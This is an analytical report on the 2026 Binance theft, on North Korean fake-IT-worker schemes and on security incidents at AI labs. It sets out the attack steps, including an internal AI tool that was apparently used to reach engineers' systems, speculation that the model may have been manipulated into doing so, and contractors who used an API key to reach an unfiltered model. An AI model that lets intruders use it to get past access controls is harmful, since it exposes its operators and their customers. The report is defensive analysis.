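Binance published an initial incident report on 3 November. The cryptocurrency blog Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* of 6 November summarises it in the most detail, and news coverage agrees with it on the main steps. The account comes from the victim, and unlike in the Bybit case, no second company had a reason to challenge it. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the sequence of events and the loss figures were still subject to investigation and independent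 review.

### From one engineer's computer to three

In June 2026 an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. According to a later news report, the malware was hidden in an advertisement, so the engineer may have clicked on a sponsored search result.

Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. Nothing published suggests that Binance missed any malicious programs in June, as JumpCloud had in 2023. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets, and no clean-up could undo that.

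In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job platform and mentioned the engineer's experience at Binance. A supposed human resources employee held the first interview and shared personal social media posts to build rapport. The next interviewer claimed to be the chief executive of a company that did not exist, and asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware, onto a work computer.

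The hackers may have chosen this engineer because of what they learned in June. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer was looking for a new job, so the hackers could also have found the person on the platform. The supposed chief executive appeared on a video call. Japanese officials had recommended video calls after the DMM Bitcoin theft as a way to test unknown contacts, but a call can only expose impostors who refuse to appear.

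Binance's security software did not detect the malware. *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap published in The Korea Herald, quotes Binance as calling it "0-day malware undetected by endpoint tools". "Zero-day" usually refers to a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, but the published accounts describe a malicious project that the engineer downloaded and set up, which would not have required such a flaw. Binance probably meant that the malware was too new for its security products to recognise. That is a weaker excuse than an unknown flaw, because the company could have kept a stranger's code off the work computer without recognising the malware.

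On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more systems. One belonged to a third engineer. The other belonged to the first engineer, whose computer Binance had replaced four months earlier. The first engineer's system held a token for launching containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. The attackers waited nine days before using the token.

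### What is public about the AI tool

Onchain Diary points out that Binance has disclosed when the attackers used the AI tool and what they gained, but not how the tool helped them. Yonhap describes the tool as a springboard to the container token. This fits the rest of the account, since the token was on one of the two systems the attackers reached that day.

Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the tool malfunctioned. It may have worked as Binance intended while an intruder used it through an employee's account, in which case the mistake was to give the tool or the account too much access. Or the attackers may have manipulated the AI model into doing something it should have refused. Each case would need a different fix, and other companies cannot know which lesson to draw until Binance says more. Binance may not be able to reconstruct everything, because the attackers'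 tools reportedly destroyed their own traces.

Some coverage claimed more about the AI tool's role than the evidence supports. Constantin opens by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of Binance's wallets, but according to the timeline in the same article, they used it to reach the engineers' systems. They emptied the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials. Makhana Mornings is more careful, noting that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

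According to the little that Binance has disclosed, a tool provided for its staff helped the intruders get from one infected computer to others. In earlier cases, intruders did this by collecting passwords, as at 3CX, or because an employee forwarded an infected file, as at Radiant. Engineers at AI labs use internal AI tools heavily, so the labs have at least as much reason as Binance to ask what an intruder could reach through such a tool.

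### Whose AI made the difference

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's AI. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal listed the other steps: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Security experts have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI, but few have asked what hackers could do with the AI that companies give their own staff. According to Segal, this is the first large incident on the public record in which hackers used a company's own AI.

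More than a week before Segal spoke, others had emphasized the attackers' AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, warned on 2 November that AI would soon make such attacks much more powerful. The next day Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

These views conflict less than they seem to. Segal argues that the attackers did not need AI, but they may still have used it, for example to write the malware or prepare the false identities. Roberts was mainly making a prediction. Zhao's remark was also general, although 24/7 Wall St. presents it as blaming AI for the breach, and Zhao has an obvious interest in an explanation that makes Binance look less careless. Segal has the better case on the published facts, because Binance has confirmed that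 the attackers used its tool, while their use of AI is speculation.

Segal's claim that the case is the first depends on the word "large", because an AI model had already helped add a North Korean package to a small trading program. It is also unclear how much the AI tool contributed at Binance. The attackers had already infected an engineer's computer and knew whom they wanted to reach, so they might have succeeded without the tool.

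Segal also explained why a fake interview can stay hidden after the malware has run. An employee who becomes suspicious cannot report it without admitting that they used a company laptop to look for another job. Segal did not know whether this happened at Binance, but at least 19 days passed between the September interviews and the attackers' next known step, and an early report could have made a great difference. Segal recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

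Segal also advises running unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, because nobody can reliably tell a fake interview from a real one. This advice does little to promote Cybore's own product, a system for detecting suspicious activity during Zoom calls.

### The evening of 29 October

At 20:05 UTC the attackers signed in to the third engineer's computer. They used credentials from the first engineer's computer to launch a container, and ran a malicious program against the signing service. By 20:09 five hot wallets had sent them 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. They also took about 970,500 units of Solana's currency, 44.2 million Optimism tokens and 18,270 bitcoin. TRM Labs traced the stolen funds across ten blockchains, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft*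 (2026).

The attackers used a different method on Ethereum, where an account can give a program permission to act on its behalf. They had the signing service authorise their own program to act for one of Binance's hot wallets. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* of 30 October, based on the public ledger, dates the permission to 20:20. Four minutes later the attackers moved 167,464 ether, $1.6 billion in the stablecoin USDT and dozens of other tokens out of that wallet in one step. A second Binance wallet sent another 28,006 ether to the same address.

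As at Bybit, the decisive signature gave away control of the wallet rather than moving the money itself, so a limit on the size of each transfer might not have helped. To prevent the theft, a person or an automatic check had to recognise that the request would give an unknown program control of the wallet. It is unclear what checks Binance's signing service made.

### Why halting withdrawals was not enough

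Binance suspended withdrawals as a precaution, but this could not by itself end the theft. The suspension stopped Binance from processing customers' requests, which the attackers' program on Ethereum did not depend on. The program's permission to move funds was recorded on the public ledger, so it could keep moving them until Binance cancelled the permission there.

The permission was difficult to cancel because the wallet used multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a piece of the key and sign together. Onchain Diary reports that no single key could therefore revoke the permission, and that Binance had to work out a procedure during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56, almost four hours after the theft began. Binance removed the permission 14 minutes later.

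Splitting keys made them harder to steal, and Binance found no sign that anyone had stolen one. But it did not prevent misuse of the signing service, and it slowed Binance's attempt to regain control.

The delay probably added little to the loss. The final transfer was less than 2% of the ether that the attackers took in one step at 20:24. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) also describes the funds as stolen in minutes. To prevent most of the damage, Binance would have had to shut down the signing service within about 20 minutes of the first transfer, or have the service refuse such requests.

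### Frozen, seized and replaced

By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. Bybit's recovered and frozen funds came to about 5% of its loss, and Drift froze only about 1%.

The difference is mostly due to how much the thieves took in stablecoins, which the issuers can freeze. A week after the theft, the first address to receive the Ethereum funds still held about $1.175 billion in USDT and $823 million in USDC. These frozen balances account for about $2 billion of the $2.85 billion. Other exchanges and the bridges that move funds between blockchains also helped stop money. The issuers acted quickly, but the attackers had taken $1.6 billion in USDT from one wallet, so they apparently moved or exchanged more than $400 million of it before the freeze. By 30 October they had gathered about 195,460 ether, which no issuer can freeze,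 at a new address.

Freezing the money keeps it from the thieves but does not return it to Binance. In November, SecurityWeek reported that, according to the FBI, the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, which may be a step toward returning it. That is close to the amount of frozen USDT, so the government may have seized that same balance. If so, adding the seizure to Binance's $2.85 billion would count the money twice.

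Binance promised to cover all losses from its own funds and an emergency reserve. It bought cryptocurrency to replace what the thieves had taken, and reported that it had replaced about 90% by 31 October, 95% by 2 November and 98% by 4 November. The incident report dates the 98% figure to 31 October, as does EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026), but this is probably a mistake, since Binance's own update from that day gave about 90%. These percentages measure how much of the loss Binance had replaced, not how much of the stolen cryptocurrency it had recovered.

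Binance was processing withdrawals again by 1 November. On 26 November it announced that it had restored withdrawals, apart from interruptions on a few networks, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026).

### How the first explanation changed

In its first explanation, the *Security Incident Update* published within hours, early on 30 October, Binance said the theft "may involve" the laptop of one DevOps engineer, a specialist who deploys and runs a company's software. The report that followed four days later described a much longer attack.

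| | Notice of 30 October | Report of 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Computers involved | One engineer's laptop | Three engineers' computers |
| How the attackers got in | Not stated | A tampered tool in June and a fake job interview in September |
| Internal AI tool | Not mentioned | Helped the attackers reach two engineers' systems |
| Route to the funds | Access to a container, then unauthorised withdrawals | A container launched with stolen credentials, then the signing service |
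| Loss | About $6.3 billion | About $6.34 billion |
| Frozen or intercepted | About $3 billion | About $2.85 billion |

The notice was incomplete but not wrong. The laptop it mentions probably belonged to the first engineer, because Onchain Diary describes that person as a DevOps engineer and the token for launching containers was on that computer. Both versions involve a container, and neither involves a stolen private key. The second figure for frozen funds is lower than the first, but this does not necessarily mean that any money escaped. The first was a round number, and Binance said the second could change with market prices and further accounting.

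On 31 October, between the two publications, EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026) reported that investigators were examining vulnerabilities in the company's systems but had not established that the attackers used any of them. In the later account, the main weakness was the token, which let anyone who had it launch a program that the signing service would obey.

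The first notices of such thefts tend to describe the end of the attack, because investigators start with the stolen money and work backwards. The notice of 30 October did not mention the colleague who went to a job interview or the AI tool, so a company that read only that notice might have checked its DevOps laptops for malware and looked no further.

Binance has since rebuilt its systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials and tokens (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*). It is also investing more in AI-enabled detection and setting up a fund for security research, according to the Jerusalem Post's news report of 3 November, *Binance*. Withdrawing the credentials closes the route that the attackers used. The value of better detection is harder to judge, because Binance detected the first infection in June and still lost the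 money in October.

### The FBI's attribution and North Korea's denial

The FBI accused TraderTraitor of the theft (Fadilpašić, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance in record cryptocurrency*, 2026). On 3 November Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, rejected the finding as a "grave political provocation". When Yonhap asked the US State Department about the denial, a spokesperson called North Korean cybercrime a global problem but offered no further evidence.

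The exchange of statements therefore gave outsiders little new evidence. The best public evidence is still the link that Chainalysis found to the proceeds of the Bitget theft. The method described in Binance's report also fits TraderTraitor, which used a fake recruiter and a coding test against Ginco in 2024. But other North Korean groups also use fake job interviews, so the resemblance supports attributing the theft to North Korea more than to TraderTraitor specifically.

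### How much should an exchange keep in hot wallets?

The thieves could take only what Binance kept online. Unchained had asked why Bybit kept $1.5 billion in a single wallet, and the same question applies to Binance. The wallet that the attackers emptied at 20:24 held $1.6 billion in USDT alone, more than Bybit's entire loss.

The attackers took $6.34 billion. Onchain Diary compares the withdrawals of 1 November with a total of $171 billion, apparently the value of the assets on the exchange, which would make the theft only about 3.7% of those assets. Binance still had to replace the full amount. A smaller company with the same percentage of its assets online would have lost less, but a company that lost as much and had less money of its own might have closed, as DMM Bitcoin did.

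Binance can point to how much its customers withdraw. On 1 November it paid out $4.65 billion in nine and a half hours, while customers deposited about $1 billion. An exchange that could not meet such demand would look insolvent, which would encourage more people to withdraw. An exchange also has to keep a separate supply of each cryptocurrency on each blockchain, since it cannot use spare bitcoin to pay someone who wants ether.

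But withdrawals were exceptionally high that day because of the theft. Even at that rate, the stolen amount would have covered about 13 hours. On an ordinary Thursday, Binance could probably have kept much less in its hot wallets and refilled them several times a day.

An exchange that keeps less in its hot wallets has less to lose if someone takes over its signing service, but it has to refill them more often. Each refill requires people to approve a transfer out of offline storage, which gives attackers another chance to mislead the approvers. The Bybit hackers struck during such a transfer. An exchange could reduce both risks by making the refills small as well as frequent and by dividing its offline reserves among several wallets, as Bybit could have done.

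## North Korean workers hired under false identities

In the Binance theft, the hackers posed as an employer and interviewed one of the company's engineers. North Korea also has programmers apply for real remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They do the work and pass much of their salary to the state. A small number have also stolen cryptocurrency or data from their employers, using the logins and often the laptops that the companies had given them.

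### How the scheme works

A North Korean programmer in China or Pyongyang must first pass as someone a Western company could lawfully hire. American officials issued the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) in July with ten allied countries, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The alert describes forged identity documents and job-site accounts opened with images of other people's documents. Proxies abroad supply some of these images and may also attend interviews or meet the employer in person.

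An American company usually sends a new remote employee a laptop, and having it shipped to an address in China would expose the worker. So a helper in the United States receives the machine, keeps it running at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a house with many such machines a laptop farm. The employer pays the wages into the bank account of another person, who keeps a fee and forwards the rest.

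American helpers now also take drug tests and sit through interviews for pay, according to an updated FBI advisory of October 2026 summarised in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). The North Korean workers look for people who are short of money. Some workers also hire freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do the job itself, so an employer might interview an American, send a laptop to Texas and receive code written in Pakistan, while a North Korean collects the wages. In an earlier notice, the FBI (2025) listed helpers who bought AI services for the workers and set up front companies that offered contract staff.

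Each team has a manager and a quota of at least $10,000 a month per worker, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. About half of the income goes to the organisation that controls the team, such as the Munitions Industry Department or the Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry. A worker may keep as little as 5–10% of the income after further payments to the government, partners and superiors.

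### Prosecutions and estimates of scale

One of the largest prosecutions was of Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. Fortune (2025) reported that workers who used it collected about $17.1 million from 309 American businesses under the stolen identities of nearly 70 people. Chapman had labelled each laptop with the company and identity it was used for. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme* adds that she hosted more than 90 machines and shipped another 49 devices abroad.

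The companies that hired the workers she helped included a Silicon Valley technology company, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. The workers also applied to two US government agencies, mostly without success.

In June 2025, investigators searched 21 suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized nearly 200 computers. They said the workers involved had found jobs at more than 100 American companies (The Hacker News, 2025). In September 2026, they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices. An indictment published the following month charges 14 people over jobs that paid about $3 million at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department would not say whether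 the indictment and the Texas searches were connected.

Wages averaged roughly $55,000 per employer in the Chapman case and $43,000 in the 2026 indictment. A worker who meets the monthly quota would earn that in four to six months, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. The number of searches may be growing because investigators have become better at finding the houses, so the increase does not show that the scheme is growing.

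Estimates of the scheme's total income are less certain than they appear. When the US Treasury sanctioned six people and two organisations in March 2026, it put the scheme's 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Holland & Knight gives $800 million as a yearly figure. The monitoring team estimated $350–800 million for 2024, so the figure cited in 2026 is the top of an older range.

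The team's own count of about 1,600 to 3,100 workers in early 2025, including those inside North Korea, supports the lower end. At the team's reported average of $10,000 a month each, they would bring in $200–370 million a year. Even 3,100 workers would each have to earn more than $21,000 a month to reach $800 million. But the team calls its count conservative, and a United Nations panel estimated 3,000 to 10,000 workers in 2023, so $800 million is possible. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* shows that another figure in circulation, 100,000 workers, includes people in sewing factories and on building sites.

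### Workers who stole from their employers

The monitoring team lists 40 cryptocurrency thefts between January 2024 and September 2025 that it attributes to North Korea. The total stolen by each culprit gives a rough idea of how much the workers steal.

| Attributed to | Thefts | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | 14 | $2,582 million | $184 million |
| CryptoCore | 7 | $82 million | $12 million |
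| Citrine Sleet | 1 | $50 million | $50 million |
| IT workers | 10 | $23 million | $2.3 million |
| Unidentified North Koreans | 8 | $100 million | $12 million |

The workers carried out a quarter of the thefts but took less than 1% of the money. Their thefts in 2024 were worth about 3–6% of their estimated wages for that year. These figures may overstate theft by employees, because the list does not give the method of each theft, and the workers may have broken into some of these companies from outside.

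The Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme*, published in June 2025, describes the best-documented cases. The four men travelled to the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and worked there as a team. Around December 2020, a blockchain company in Atlanta hired Kim Kwang Jin, who was using a stolen identity. Around May 2021, a Serbian cryptocurrency company hired Jong Pong Ju, who called himself Bryan Cho.

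Once their employers trusted them, both men got projects that gave them access to company funds. Jong allegedly took about $175,000 in February 2022. A month later Kim allegedly took about $740,000 by changing the code of two of the Atlanta company's blockchain programs. The money went to exchange accounts that the group had opened with false Malaysian documents and that the other two defendants controlled. No court has tested these charges.

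Kim had been in the job for about 15 months and Jong for about nine. The Drift hackers won their targets' trust in only six months, but they had to pay for travel and intermediaries, whereas Kim's and Jong's employers paid them throughout.

Workers who steal usually lose their jobs, which helps explain why most only collect a salary. Jong's theft was worth about a year and a half of average pay, and Kim's about six years. A worker who maintains a retailer's website would rarely have the chance to steal that much. Others have tried to steal while keeping their jobs. North Korean developers at an unnamed American company took more than $50,000 in 30 small instalments over several months, according to a US government advisory quoted by Vulners.

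The largest known theft by a hired developer took about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million, from Munchables, a game on the Blast blockchain, on 26 March 2024. Munchables later recovered the money. The Block's *Munchables recovers $62 million taken in security breach* explains that the game's programs let one of its developers move funds at will. Blockworks' *Blast dapp hack was an inside job* reports that another company had reviewed the game's code and found nothing, because the developer had installed an altered version that the reviewers never saw. Safe's reviewers missed the change behind the Bybit theft for a similar reason.

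The thief returned everything the next day without a ransom. Munchables said only that the developer had agreed to hand over the keys. The monitoring team suggests the thief gave the money back because it was very hard to move. Blast's bridge to other blockchains imposed a 14-day wait, and outside services accepted at most three ether at a time, so emptying the wallet through them would have taken about 5,800 transfers. The thief cashed out $6,220.

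The Munchables theft is well established as the work of an insider, but it is less certain that the insider was North Korean. At the time, Claims Journal (2024) described talk of North Korean involvement as unsubstantiated. The monitoring team later blamed "probable" North Korean workers, citing a private company, but left Munchables off its list of 40 thefts. It may have omitted the theft because the money was returned, or because the attribution did not meet its standard.

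Workers have also taken data, usually as leverage. Mandiant told the monitoring team that, from late October 2024, more workers who had just lost their jobs threatened to publish their former employers' data, including source code for internal projects, or give it to a competitor. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) cites a September 2026 advisory about a worker who extorted a company in a payment dispute and then published its code. Governments and investigators rarely name the employers, so outsiders cannot check how much the workers took. Still, the cases suggest that some workers copy whatever their job lets them see and keep it in case it becomes useful. An AI lab has more to lose from this copying than from the theft of a cryptocurrency wallet.

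### Do the workers let the hackers in?

Security Magazine warns that the workers "may share access" to company systems and so enable other attacks. The FBI's July alert says they are "involved in" data and cryptocurrency theft, which could mean that they steal or that they help others steal.

The best evidence linking the workers to hackers comes from the September advisory by the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia (Starks, 2026, *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*). It concerns WaterPlum, also known as Contagious Interview, a hacking group that poses as AI or blockchain companies and infects job applicants' computers. The group infected at least 30,000 devices between December 2025 and July 2026. Japanese police, who had shut down a laptop farm, found that WaterPlum and the workers had used the same internet addresses to reach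 such farms and to apply for jobs at Japanese cryptocurrency companies. According to the advisory, both operate under the Munitions Industry Department. A year earlier, the monitoring team had been unable to say who ran WaterPlum.

North Koreans also got jobs using identity documents stolen from WaterPlum's victims. This is cooperation, but the hackers helped the workers, which is the reverse of what the warnings describe.

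Other evidence shows the same people doing both IT work and hacking. The monitoring team names a manager of IT workers who developed a fake online game to steal cryptocurrency in early 2024. Microsoft independently attributed a malicious game of the same name to Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean hacking group. One office of the Reconnaissance General Bureau does both freelance programming and hacking. Recorded Future (2025) links the workers to espionage, and CrowdStrike uses the name Famous Chollima for both the workers and a group that runs fake job interviews.

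None of this firmly connects the workers with TraderTraitor, which belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, not the Munitions Industry Department. According to published accounts, none of the thefts from Ronin, DMM Bitcoin, Radiant, Bybit, Drift and Binance began with a North Korean employee. The June 2024 theft of $55 million from the exchange BTCTurk is a possible exception. The monitoring team's report attributes it to IT workers in one passage, citing a private company, and to TraderTraitor in its list of thefts. The two groups may have worked together, or the team's sources may have disagreed.

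There is therefore good evidence that workers and some hackers share managers, identities and internet connections, but only weak evidence that workers give hackers access to their employers' systems. Such a handover would be easy to miss, because a company that discovers a North Korean on its payroll has reasons to keep quiet, and investigators of a later break-in might conclude that someone had stolen the employee's password. The FBI notes that several people often operate one worker's account, so it would also be easy to let a hacker use it.

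### How an insider differs from an intruder

The Binance hackers spent four months infecting engineers' computers before they could use the signing service, whereas the developers in Atlanta and Serbia were given access as part of an assignment. When such a worker signs in, the password and second factor are correct, and the connection comes from a company laptop at the address on file. Firewalls and login checks are designed to keep outsiders out, so they don't stop someone the company has already given access.

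Much of the advice on detecting intruders does not apply either. After the DMM Bitcoin theft, Japanese officials recommended looking for sessions on computers the company had not issued or sessions active while the employee's own machine was off. These checks can expose a thief who has copied an employee's session token, but not a worker who uses their own account on the laptop the company issued. The company can detect remote-control software on that laptop if it looks for it and does not use similar software itself. Otto reports that the FBI considers no single warning sign enough, because the workers' habits resemble those of other remote staff. An earlier FBI (2025) notice advises employers to examine a suspected worker's network activity, which helps only after someone is suspicious.

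An insider's job also limits what they can access, and going further means breaking rules on an account the company can monitor. The risk of being caught usually deters employees, who could lose their reputation or go to prison, but it deters a programmer much less if they work from abroad under a false identity.

Hired workers can also undermine two-party authorisation if two members of one North Korean team approve each other's requests. Jong recommended a colleague called Peter Xiao to the Serbian company, which hired him. Prosecutors say that Xiao was Chang Nam Il, another defendant. At Munchables, an independent investigator concluded that four developers linked to the thief were probably the same person. Bybit's three approvers were honest but relied on the same false page, whereas colluding workers could defeat the rule even if they saw exactly what they were approving.

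## What is publicly known of attempts on AI companies

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Even the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times reported on 4 December treat such a theft as a future danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the reviews as warning of catastrophic misuse if someone stole the companies' most advanced models.

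The incidents that have become public are less serious. No company or prosecutor has reported that anyone took weights in the cases below.

| Incident | Company | What the people responsible obtained | Evidence of a state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's copying (2022–2023) | Google | More than 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software | A judge found it insufficient |
| Phishing of staff (2024) | OpenAI | Nothing, according to OpenAI | OpenAI suspected a group based in China |
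| Malicious axios update (2026) | OpenAI | Probably nothing of great value | A North Korean group, with no sign that it chose OpenAI |
| Misuse of an API key (2026) | Anthropic | Use of several models | None reported |
| Hidden recorder (2026) | OpenAI | Unclear | The charge is for illegal recording, not spying for a state |
| Job applicants with false identities | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

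### False applicants and false senders

At least one frontier lab has had applicants who resemble the North Korean programmers described above. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors in a securities filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

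This sentence describes something that has already happened, so it is better evidence than a general warning, which a company about to sell shares has good reason to include because investors may sue over a risk it left out. Anthropic did not mention North Korea in the sentence, say how many applicants there were or reveal whether it had hired any of them. It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which checking applicants' identities would not prevent.

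The labs have become more worried. A Financial Times investigation from the same month, summarised by Constantin, found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other Meta staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). The companies have also grown quickly, so hiring numbers are a poor guide to how often anyone attacks them.

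The New York Times reported on 2 December that foreign spies were targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The newspaper cited court records and more than 20 interviews, and named China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as sources of the threat. It also found that the Trump administration had disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce department strike force against technology theft. Former officials and security staff are well placed to notice a trend in spying, but some of them also have a financial interest in concern about it.

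In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a suspected China-based group known as SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails to its employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help, and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI said its existing security measures had kept the emails out of work inboxes.

Two years later, a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). Proofpoint, the security company that described the campaign, found that the hackers wanted the logins of AI policy experts. These experts do not normally have access to model weights, so the hackers were probably trying to learn about policy.

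### Engineers accused of taking secrets

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone furthest in court. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he uploaded the documents to a personal account on Google's cloud service. The documents described the chips and software platform that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. They could help a competitor build a similar data centre but would not give it a finished model.

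Ding began copying while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models. Business Today (2026) reports that he also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

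In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the thefts as done for China's benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

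Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, so one figure is probably a typo. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

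Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding's defence against the espionage charges, but it reflects poorly on Google's security at the time that an employee without much of a plan could copy confidential files for 11 months. The case does not show whether he could have copied weights in the same way, because a few thousand pages are a tiny amount of data and would not have triggered an upload limit meant to stop terabytes of weights.

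OpenAI discovered its case much faster. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room where people often discussed unpublished research. OpenAI determined that someone had put it there about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

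The evidence in the complaint is mostly physical. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed him checking behind the television (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. The FBI says Alfozan and two family members had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

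Senior officials described the arrest as a matter of national security, and the attorney general referred to an alleged attempt "to steal sensitive communications". But prosecutors charged Alfozan only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to Tucker, the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

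Prosecutors have alleged a state's involvement more directly in a case involving Palantir, an American data and defence company that does not train frontier models. In November 2026 they charged Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and stalking, among other offences. According to the FBI, the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), an opinion article, reports that he allegedly followed Palantir employees, watched their homes and tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops. The FBI also found a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. These allegations are untested too, but they suggest that a state may study a technology company's employees in person as well as online.

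### Contractors who used Anthropic's models without permission

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a problem at the companies that supply its training data. A few contractors there had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models that were not part of their work. This access was available for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

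The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights. When someone queries a model with an API key, its weights stay on the servers that run it. Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it could not have cut off someone who had copied the weights. Anthropic said that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks. Unauthorised users can also train an imitation of a model on its answers, which is called distillation, but published accounts do not suggest that these contractors did so.

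As in the DMM Bitcoin theft, the weakness was at a supplier. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, and the suppliers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers. It was thinking of people who wanted help with biological weapons, but a supplier that could not screen them out would probably not have done much better against North Korean applicants with forged documents and paid stand-ins.

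Anthropic's security staff also had limited visibility into this part of the business. The company learned of the misuse from a tip, much as Sky Mavis learned of the Ronin theft from a customer. Anthropic later conceded that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

### The assessments of December 2026

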